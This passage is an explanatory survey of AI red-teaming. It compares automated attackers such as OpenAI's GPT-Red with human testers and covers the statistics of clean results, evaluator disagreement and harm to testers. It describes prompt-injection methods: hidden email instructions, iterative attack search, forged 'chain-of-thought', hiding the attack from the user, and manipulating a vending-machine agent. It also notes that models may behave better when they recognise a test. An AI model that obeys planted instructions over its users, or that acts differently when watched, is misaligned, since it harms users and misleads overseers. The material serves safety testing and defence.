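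Testers may also lack the standing to insist on a repair. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that policy analysts, product managers and other specialists increasingly share the work, which "competes for time and attention within product release cycles". More departments bring more knowledge, but each may assume that another will follow up a finding.

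We can't tell from these interviews how common the obstacles are. More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had less than a year's experience of red-teaming, and several were university researchers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed mostly PhD students and only three people from industry. But the accounts of late testing are specific enough to suggest some remedies.

Ren and colleagues recommend involving red-teamers throughout development, while a design is still easy to change. Majumdar and colleagues would start before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the product needs AI at all and what it must never do. At that stage, a tester could have asked why the email assistant needed to read twenty messages at once, and the engineers could have changed the plan in an afternoon.

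Early testing can't replace a test of the finished product, which may have faults that the plan did not, so the company needs to leave time for repairs between the last exercise and the release. It also helps to decide before testing begins which findings would delay the launch, since managers will find it harder to be strict once they have announced a date. Ahmad and colleagues go further and say someone outside the company should set these thresholds, along with rules on who is accountable for the risks testers discover.

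## People compared with automated attackers

The email company could automate part of its testing. In automated red-teaming, a program or another AI model writes and refines the attacks. It can run all night and costs only the computing. Researchers have published at least three comparisons of automated and human attackers. Automated attackers did better in two and people in the other, but each comparison counted something different.

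### How an automated attacker works

Suppose a program is designed to make the email assistant send a contract to a stranger. It writes ten emails with hidden instructions, sends each one to a copy of the assistant and records what happens. A judge, usually another model, then scores the results. An email might get 1 if the assistant ignores the instruction, 6 if it opens the contract and 10 if it sends it. The program drops the emails that scored 1, writes variations on the one that scored 6 and tries again.

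In the search attack that Nasr and colleagues used on some of the defences they tested, each attempt received written feedback and a critic model's score from 1 to 10, and both guided the next rewrite. If the program had received only a success or failure result, all failed attempts would have looked the same, and it would have had nothing to guide its next rewrite.

A search leaves the attacking model unchanged, while reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the kinds of attack that have worked, and this carries over to new targets. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks unreliable against language models because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

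Human red-teamers also propose attacks, judge the results and revise, but they can change the goal too. A tester who sees a salary in the wrong summary can set the contract aside and investigate the salary. The program would score that summary 1 because no contract left the inbox.

An automated attacker that is rewarded for success also tends to repeat whatever has worked, a problem called mode collapse. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new but ineffective attacks.

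### Training the attacker and defender together

Self-play trains an attacker and a defender at the same time, which makes repeating the same attack less rewarding. When the attacker finds a trick that works, the defender learns to resist it, so the attacker has to find another. *SEAS* (2024), an early relative of this method, improved an attacking model and its target over repeated rounds.

OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, a model that specialises in prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026), the training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs, which turn a raw language model into a product.

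Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as a web page banner or the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, while the defending models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. If defenders had been rewarded only for resisting attacks, they could have learned to ignore every email, including those they needed for the task.

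By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections work on the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities and no increase in needless refusals.

The 0.05% shows how well the model resists an attacker it has trained against, and a different attacker might do better. Outsiders can't run GPT-Red to compare it with other attackers. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps it inside the company because it works too well to release.

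### Crucible

Crucible is a free website, run by the security company Dreadnode, where people solve puzzles by attacking language models. Many of the puzzles involve extracting a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these puzzles. Users could type prompts into a chat window or write a program to send them.

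The researchers measured how often users eventually solved the challenges they tried. Users who worked only by hand solved 47.6%, and users who automated at least some of their work solved 69.5%. Within the automated group, users succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 cases where they relied entirely on automation and in 63.1% of the 187 cases where they also worked by hand.

Users chose their own method, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. Someone who can write an attack program is likely to know more about security and may be more determined. The reported averages are 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8 for manual ones. The first figure can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain more attempts than the whole dataset, but the difference is probably still large. The extra attempts could explain much of the gap in results.

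Some of the selection makes automation look less effective than it is. A user who solves a puzzle by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program, so the manual group gets most of the easy successes. Selection may also explain why users who combined both methods did worse than those who only automated, since many of them may have turned to a program after failing by hand.

The choice of challenges explains little of the gap. Automated attacks had a higher success rate than manual attacks on 25 of the 30 challenges. If manual users had attempted the same mix of challenges as automated users, and succeeded on each as often as they actually did, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly their actual rate.

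Two cases show the strengths of automated and manual attacks. One program tried 614 variations on a request for a forbidden database table and succeeded with a misspelling of the table's name. A person would probably have given up long before that. On another challenge, a user working by hand got the secret on the twelfth try by presenting the request as a riddle game. Successful manual users were typically about five times faster than automated ones, although the easy puzzles account for some of the difference.

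### Nasr and colleagues' 29 scenarios

Nasr and colleagues compared their search attack with the participants in their online contest on 29 scenarios that both attempted. The participants collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 69%.

That 100% is the combined score of a crowd, usually of up to 500 people per scenario, while the search had a single run of up to 800 tries. A crowd can score 100% even if most of its members are poor attackers. If each of 100 people has a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

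The search would also benefit from more runs, since its results vary a lot between runs. If all the scenarios were equally hard, two independent runs would together break 90% of them, though in practice both would probably fail on some of the same ones.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, which broke 69%. The other two did worse than the search. The researchers could identify the best person only after seeing the scores, and participants put more effort into some scenarios than others. On this evidence, the search was about as good as a strong contestant and clearly worse than the whole crowd.

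The crowd of human attackers generally needed fewer tries than the automated search to break a scenario. But Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking attackers by number of tries, because a person takes much longer to write each attack than a program does.

### The contest behind the GPT-Red test

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The original ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The model used tools such as email or shopping software in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer by looking at the screen in 8.

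The organisers set the user's request, the place where the attacker could plant text and the harmful action the attacker had to make the agent take. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it.

Attackers usually also had to keep the user from noticing. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked that the agent's final reply didn't reveal the attack. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which a real attacker often wouldn't. But they could plant only one piece of text and could not continue the attack after the agent responded.

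About 3.2% of attempts succeeded overall. The rate was 4.8% for agents using tools, 3.1% for agents operating a computer and 2.5% for coding agents. The number of successes rose steadily with the number of attempts, so participants had apparently not run out of attacks that worked.

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. In 63 nearly identical attacks, one person told the agent that it was inside a simulation. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

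In OpenAI's copy of the contest, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

The 13% is puzzling because people did much better in the original contest. They broke 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) on Claude Opus 4.5, the smallest share for any model. They must therefore have broken at least 35% on GPT-5.1, even though it joined the contest late and received the fewest attempts. The organisers' collection of successful attacks supports this. It contains 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine per scenario, so they must come from at least 13 scenarios.

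The 13% therefore can't be the original crowd's score. OpenAI does not say how many people took part in its version, how experienced they were or how many tries each side had, so the gap between 13% and 84% doesn't show how GPT-Red would compare with a group of experts who had a month. The 84% is still good evidence that GPT-Red can carry out attacks in situations it has not seen before.

### Why the figures differ so much

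The table puts the comparisons side by side.

| Comparison | People | Automated attacker | What counts as a success for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible | 47.6% | 69.5% | One user solves one challenge |
| 29 scenarios, whole crowd | 100% | 69% | Anyone breaks the scenario |
| 29 scenarios, best individual | 75% | 69% | That person breaks the scenario |
| GPT-Red test | 13% | 84% | People break the scenario, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tried |

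The "people" in the table range from a typical website visitor to a crowd of hundreds. Crucible's figure is an average that includes many beginners, and 41% of its users never solved a challenge. In Nasr and colleagues' crowd, a beginner's failures didn't affect the result once someone else had succeeded.

The automated attackers differ just as much. Crucible's users wrote their own programs in 2024 and early 2025. Nasr and colleagues used a general search method without training it for the task. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red, at great expense, to do what the test measured.

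A company choosing between people and software needs to compare them at equal cost. If the email company can afford five testers for a week, it should find out what they would achieve and what an automated attacker could do for the same money. A crowd's 100% result is weak evidence of what five testers would achieve, and the company can't buy GPT-Red.

### Do only people invent new kinds of attack?

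Defenders of human red-teaming sometimes argue that machines can only recombine known tricks. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues built fits this description. It used encodings, other languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, and the researchers noticed no completely new strategy when they looked through the results.

OpenAI reports an apparent counterexample. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" and describes as novel. The attacker plants text that resembles the model's own reasoning, so the model may continue from a conclusion it never reached. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had trained its models against GPT-Red and its predecessors.

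However, people had already used the same basic idea. In 2025 OpenAI held a public challenge to find flaws in gpt-oss, one of its open-weight models. More than 5,900 people took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by ndurner, describes how one team got past the model's rules by adding forged reasoning to the user's prompt. OpenAI trained GPT-Red's predecessors later, in the six months before July 2026.

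Participants in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed used forged reasoning too. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The one with the highest success rate, also called "Fake Chain of Thought", worked 4.3% of the time.

The 4.3% and the 95% are not directly comparable, because the 4.3% covers attempts by people of all abilities against 13 models, while OpenAI's 95% covers attacks by a specialised model on GPT-5.1 alone. GPT-Red may have developed a much more powerful version of an idea that people had already made public. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-Red could have learned the idea from its training data.

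Fake Chain-of-Thought is therefore a weak example of machine invention, but that doesn't show that machines can't invent attacks. Most people don't invent new kinds of attack either. In the same contest, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes. Four of the families each came from a single person, so a company that hires ten testers may not get one of those people.

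A new version of an old attack can also be as dangerous as a new one. If forged reasoning works 95% of the time, the company has to fix it no matter who thought of it first.

### Who chooses the goal

In all three comparisons, people chose the goals and defined success before the attacks began, so the results show only how well an attacker reaches a given goal. A tester who noticed a harm that nobody had listed, such as GPT-4o's ability to imitate its user's voice, would have received no credit for it in any of them.

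OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a real product, a vending machine in its office that an AI agent manages. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to make the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws and said that new safeguards were being tested.

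This is a more realistic test than a puzzle, because GPT-Red did not have full knowledge of the system. But someone had already thought of an attacker tampering with prices and orders. Suppose the machine also told customers what their colleagues had bought. An employee might notice that while buying a drink, but GPT-Red would not be rewarded for finding it unless someone had made it a goal.

AI models can also help choose goals. In 2024 OpenAI had GPT-4T suggest specific requests within the broad category of illicit advice, such as how to steal a car. The system in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) goes further by writing its own test cases for a given category of risk, each with a harmful scenario and a description of the expected failure. It varies the region, the culture and the situation, such as an emergency.

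When one of these test cases keeps failing to produce harm, *AutoRedTeamer* replaces it with a new one based on cases that have succeeded. This saves effort but directs the search towards weaknesses it has already found. A person or another model also has to supply the category. If the email company asked only about leaked documents, a system like this might produce a thousand good tests for leaks but none that checks whether a summary invents a deadline.

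A current model could probably suggest the invented deadline if the company asked it for a list of possible harms. The harder cases are those people recognise only when they see them, like the slightly odd tone of the sycophantic GPT-4o. To measure how well people and an automated attacker find such cases, researchers would have to give both the same product and an open brief, then judge what each reported.

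A model could also have proposed the company's rule that an unsent draft can count as a leak. But if a customer loses a contract, the company will have to explain why it accepted or rejected that rule.

### Expanding attacks that people have written

Seed2Harvest uses AI to turn human-written attacks on image generators into many more. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, began with prompts from an international contest, where people had written harmless-looking requests that produced unsafe pictures. For example, a request for an ordinary religious gathering might produce pictures of only one faith. After removing duplicates, they had 3,748 prompts, from which they selected 250 for each of four kinds of harm: bias, hate, sexual content and violence.

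The contestants had also explained how their prompts worked. The researchers identified seven strategies from these explanations, such as using a word with two meanings, changing the place, or asking for a scene *without* something, which image generators often include anyway.

Four language models then each wrote five variations of every human prompt for each strategy. From each group of 20, the researchers kept four that differed from one another. With 1,000 human prompts and seven strategies, this should have produced 28,000 new prompts, but the models refused to write some of the more sensitive ones, which left 27,650.

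The researchers gave the new prompts to five image generators. Depending on which of three automated classifiers they used, 12% to 36% of the pictures counted as unsafe, about the same as for the original prompts. The number of places mentioned rose from 58 to 535. Shannon entropy, a measure of variety, rose from 5.28 to 7.48, equivalent to going from about 39 equally common places to about 179.

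These results show that AI can expand a human collection without making the attacks much weaker. The greater variety of places is less surprising, since the new set is almost 28 times as large and one of the strategies was to change the place. The classifiers mainly detect nudity and other inappropriate content, so they are little help in judging whether the new prompts exposed stereotypes. Someone who knows the place could judge that better.

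Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Scale Gap*, applied the method to three datasets. Geographic and demographic coverage grew about 20-fold on average, and the resulting attacks were about as effective as the human ones. The researchers see the method as a way to get more out of human testers' work, not to replace them. The variations could still all miss a weakness that none of the original contestants had thought of.

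It helps to record where each test came from. *CART* (2026), another combined method, labels every attack as a replay of a stored case, an adaptation or expansion of one, or an attack the system generated without one. If 90 of 100 successful attacks on the email assistant came from stored cases, the company would know that its automated attacker was mostly checking old weaknesses and variants of them.

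People can also use automated tools to extend their own attacks, as the experts who broke one version of Anthropic's classifiers did. Mulla and colleagues similarly recommend that a person find a promising idea and a program try variations of it.

### The division of labour in late 2026

Automated attackers now do much of the red-teaming when the goal is clear and a program can check whether an attack succeeded. They are well suited to prompt injection, because software can record whether an agent sent a file or changed a price. They also produce more training data than people can. OpenAI says that human red-teaming exercises produce valuable examples, but not enough to train a robust model.

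Automation has also made testing easier to run. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an AI agent from Dreadnode that turns a plain-language goal into a series of attacks. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of 85%. Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the rate is weak evidence about the strongest models.

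Dreadnode has not formally compared its agent with human experts. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of its developers, told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, manipulation that depends on context, new combinations of flaws, and products that few people have attacked before. This is his judgement, but he has little reason to understate what his own product can do.

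The agent also has trouble with some sensitive subjects, because the model that runs it may refuse to write the attacks. For this reason, Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5 to write the attacks and judge the results in the Llama Scout test. A company that relies on an agent like this could do the least testing on the subjects with the most potential for harm.

OpenAI continues to use human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red. According to gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, the company acknowledges that it still needs people for attacks that use images or several messages. The gap in multi-message attacks is important because Li and colleagues found that longer conversations defeated defences that had resisted single messages.

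Later work has strengthened automated attackers but hasn't settled how they compare with people. Kurakin and colleagues tested their group of 16 AI agents on recent models, but they only replayed old human attacks for comparison. OpenAI again used both automated attacks and human testers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

As attacks take less effort to run, people spend more of their time deciding what the results mean. Help Net Security warns that people can easily mistake a dashboard with 232 "critical" findings for security. Someone has to work out which findings are real, which are scoring errors and which matter for the product.

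The email company could run an automated attacker every night to test the assistant for the harms it has already listed. Its human testers could then spend their time on new features, long conversations, and using the assistant as a payroll clerk would. When a tester finds a new harm, the company can add it to the list for that night's run.

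## How far the results can be trusted

Suppose the email company's testers spend 1,000 hours trying to get a document out of the latest version of the assistant and never succeed. Their failure supports a weaker claim than "the assistant is secure", and how much weaker depends on who the testers were, what the company asked them to do and who judged the results.

### What a clean result shows

If testers find breaks at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that they find none in *H* hours is e^(−*λH*). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

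e^(−*λH*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*H* ≈ 3/*H*

After 1,000 hours of testing without a break, the 95% upper bound on the break rate is 0.003 per hour, or one every 333 hours. A system that breaks once every 500 hours on average would still go 1,000 hours without a break about 14% of the time. In the bug bounty for Claude Fable 5, people spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but this could not rule out a similar group finding one in the next 1,000 hours. To rule out a rate of one break per 10,000 hours, a company would need 30,000 hours without a break, which would take ten full-time testers about a year and a half.

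Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. If none of *n* patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. That guide also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Fixed tests are also limited, because finding no harmful responses is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a harmful response. If the rate were one in 100, the chance would be only 0.5%.

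The 3/*H* bound also depends on assumptions that rarely hold in red-teaming.

Total hours can be a misleading measure of effort because the chance of finding an attack may not be constant from one hour to the next. A thousand people working one hour each put in the same total time as twenty people working fifty hours each. But if the easiest attack takes 30 hours to work out, the thousand people have almost no chance of finding it. In Anthropic's week-long public challenge, for example, all four winners finished in the last two days. A company should therefore report the hours each person worked as well as the total.

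Red-teaming results apply to attackers whose skills and motives are like the testers', and they can understate the risk from others. In one of Anthropic's classifier systems, for example, experts found universal jailbreaks that bounty hunters had missed. Results can also overstate the risk, since many real attackers are less skilled than a professional red team.

A tester who has read a filter's design has an advantage over most data thieves, so it is more reassuring when she fails to get past it. But a thief who works for one of the company's customers may know exactly which contract to ask for, while the tester has only a made-up inbox to work with. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

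Testers read the same forums and share ideas, so their attempts are not fully independent. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last response, has run only one trial. If twenty people each count as one trial and all fail, the chance that the next similar person will succeed could still be as high as 14%.

The bound also holds only if the judge notices every break. If the judge catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*H*, or one break every 167 hours in this example.

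A company can check whether its testers would have found a serious weakness by giving some of them a version that is known to have one. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, calls this a positive control. The email company could restore the old leak through drafts in one copy of the assistant and give that copy to some testers without telling them. If most of them miss the leak, the other testers' failure to break the real version is only weak evidence that it is secure.

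How often the same testers break acceptably safe systems also matters. In one of Kaur's invented examples, testers break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign then cuts the odds that a system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the testers still break 90% of unsafe systems but also break 85% of safe ones, perhaps because they report trivial faults, a failed campaign cuts the odds only to two-thirds of what they were.

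### Recruitment, pay, time and access

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six exercises, including ones on GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Crowdworkers and people at public events had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the models were tested for six or seven months. Some people with little time kept returning to subjects that easily produced harmful responses, so harder ones may have gone untested. Experts explored their subjects in more depth, but the organisers' choice of experts influenced what they found. None of the exercises gave a large crowd both an open brief and plenty of time.

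Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their interviewees' academic backgrounds influenced whether they saw red-teaming as open exploration or as sorting responses into categories. A tester who sees it as sorting is probably less likely to report something that fits no category.

Testers also tend to look for whatever earns them money. If the email company pays $500 for each leaked document, a tester who sees the wrong salary in a summary loses income by investigating it. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to report a method that works on three requests out of ten. Prizes can distort success rates too, as they probably did in Nasr and colleagues' contest, which rewarded shorter versions of attacks that already worked.

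Employees have a different incentive problem. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues warn that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its interests conflict with the company's. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend a block but usually have no power to enforce it.

Testers' access also limits what they can find. Crowds usually test a model through the interface its developer offers to customers, while experts sometimes get a version without guardrails. If an email assistant copies private messages into a log that testers can't open, they won't discover the copying however long they work.

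### How the wording of the task changes the findings

In a November 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues gave an AI attacker the briefs from five human red-teaming exercises and showed how much a brief's wording can matter. They identified thirteen ways briefs differ, including length, rewards, examples and definitions of harm. A language model then rewrote each of the five briefs for physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy, with three levels of detail for each. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific named instructions for making a particular poison.

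This produced 45 sets of instructions. The attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers ran them on five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results, which another model judged.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of harm | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
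| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |
| Description of the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |

The effect of a more specific description depended on the harm. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%, but for loss of autonomy they had the lowest, at 15.3%. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broad description to 5.3% with the specific one, which was about a poison, perhaps because the model was well guarded against such requests. A company that tested only requests about the poison would have thought the model much safer than the broad description showed it to be.

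The kind of harm tested affected an attack's odds of success almost as much as the target model did. Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model. The main patterns also appeared with a leading commercial model as the attacker or the target.

The findings on examples and definitions are weaker because these features varied only between the five original briefs, which also differed in other ways. All the factors in the analysis together explained only about 10% of the variation in outcomes. Researchers could test whether wording influences people as much as it did the AI attacker by randomly assigning human testers different briefs for the same product.

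Even so, the practical advice is sound. A company that finds few failures of a certain kind should check whether its instructions gave testers a reason to look for them. It should also publish those instructions, or at least describe them, with the results.

### Disagreement over what counts as success

Many researchers don't state what they mean by a harmful response. In a November 2026 study, Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 didn't define harm and only five developed their own definition. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever their evaluator counted as harmful.

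The researchers compared eight automated evaluators on 1,040 responses. All eight agreed on 928 of them, nearly all failed attacks, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator had marked as successful attacks.

The automated evaluators' agreement with the human annotator ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer, scored highest, and OpenAI's moderation filter scored lowest. The choice of evaluator could change which model looked safer.

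| Evaluator | Successful attacks on Llama 2 | Successful attacks on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 14 cases in which Llama 3 produced the misinformation requested, such as fake reviews. The moderation filter flagged 32 Llama 3 responses that were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench difference may be due to chance, but a researcher who used only one of these evaluators could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

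Small scoring decisions can also change the measured success rate. When one judge rated responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Evaluators can disagree about a response without either being wrong. When someone asked Llama 3 for fake news, it wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. An annotator may also be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. Because one person labelled all the responses, the study can't measure how often people would disagree. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, reviewers' agreement on how well attacks had worked was only 0.32.

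False alarms can outnumber real findings when few attacks work. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing program that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple text-matching scorers catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless responses. If 50 of 1,000 attacks work, such a scorer will flag 45 of them and 285 harmless responses, so only about 14% of its reported successes will be real.

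Using the same judge for two products doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both products, and the judge classifies 80% of each product's responses correctly. The judge could still report success rates of 46% and 60% if it tends to miss successful attacks on the first product and count failed attacks as successes on the second. The researchers recommend measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each product and each kind of attack.

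They also found supposedly harmful test questions that seemed harmless, including one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten questions meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they considered only one a clear violation. A high success rate on questions like these is weak evidence of danger.

### Reassurance without substance

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify who should do it, with what resources, or what should happen to the findings.

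All six exercises in the review found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Organisers published examples of the behaviour in only three cases and never published the full cost. They often gave so little detail about repairs that readers could not tell whether the problems had been fixed.

Majumdar and colleagues later objected that companies concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect how people, software and organisations interact with them. Kaur examined nine publicly available safety documents and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests.

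Even exact numbers can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response from Claude 2 that was worse than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Kaur notes that users needed this figure because they receive responses, not prompts.

The criticism is strongest when a company says it red-teamed a product but gives no details. Releasing a model afterwards is not in itself evidence of theatre, because the company may have fixed what testers found. The 2024 review also found that in every case, red-teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. It recommended structuring and reporting the work better and combining it with other kinds of evaluation.

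The review lists questions for organisers to answer about the version and guardrails under test, the risks in scope, the testers' expertise and incentives, the time and access they had, and who is responsible for repairs. Feffer and colleagues also want companies to name important risks that they knowingly left untested. Most of this information would be little help to an attacker.

The email company might report that twelve outside testers, who knew how the draft filter worked, spent 600 hours on version five with every guardrail on and found four ways to obtain a document. After the company repaired all four, new testers found no others in 200 hours. Nobody tested voice messages. A customer could calculate from this that a similar group might still find a break every 67 hours, and a law firm that dictates its email would know to ask for more testing.

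Anthropic has published parts of such a report for several versions of its classifiers, and OpenAI has done so for the government institutes' tests, but both left out figures that readers would need to judge some of the fixes. Outside testers make a report more credible, but less so if the company decides which of their findings to publish.

### What the work costs testers

Longer tests give stronger evidence, but testers may have to spend much of that time on disturbing material. For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. One red-teamer had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers used language, then report back to the team. The researchers found that people who were better at making a model produce harmful content could feel worse about themselves.

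The red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week with harmful content, less than most of the other workers did. Among everyone surveyed, longer exposure was associated with poorer sleep, although nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. Only nine of the people surveyed did any red-teaming, and most of them also did other content work, so the survey provides little evidence about red-teaming alone.

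A red-teamer may have to play the attacker and produce the kind of material that a content moderator only reviews. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this can cause a different kind of harm, including guilt and a changed view of oneself. They cite an experiment in which people showed signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a virtual character, though they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker when the character communicated only by text. But they also note that the people in Anthropic's early red-teaming exercise felt positive about the task.

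When Kim and colleagues ran sessions with people targeted by a stereotype, participants' distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations, a large effect, and their negative emotions rose by about as much. Some described a pounding heartbeat, shame or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. The study had no comparison group and did not measure participants again later, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the biased responses or how long it lasted. The researchers offered counselling, and nobody reported lasting distress to them.

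*I've Seen Enough* (2025) suggests that moderation may put some workers at higher risk of mental health problems and that red-teaming could do the same. But nobody assessed the moderators before they started, so some of their problems may have existed already.

Organisers have several ways to reduce the harm. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists warnings, breaks, mood checks, the right to opt out and a choice of topics. Kim and colleagues screened applicants, assigned trained researchers to watch for distress, paid people in full even if they stopped early, and offered a guided breathing exercise after the task. Pendse and colleagues borrow ideas from actors, such as talking with others after playing a disturbing role, and using a separate account for the work so that logging out marks the end of the role.

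Researchers have barely tested these measures on red-teamers. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, workers rated disconnecting from work as the most useful way of coping, at 4.1 out of 5, and gave professional support 3.9. Everyone had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. One worker disliked the therapy because the sessions excluded problems from outside work.

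Some measures that protect testers also change what the tests can find. A red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring to use prompts someone else had written, but a tester who only works through a list is running a fixed test. If everyone on a team opts out of material about child abuse, the company must find other testers or report that it didn't test for this material. Using an automated attacker doesn't spare people from disturbing content, because they still have to check its results. Feffer and colleagues read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while checking results for their 2026 study.

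Too much exposure to harmful content can also make the results less reliable. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to such content can cloud a person's judgement. After six hours of violent material, a tester may rate as mild a response that would have alarmed her in the first hour. Shorter shifts would protect her and make her ratings more consistent.
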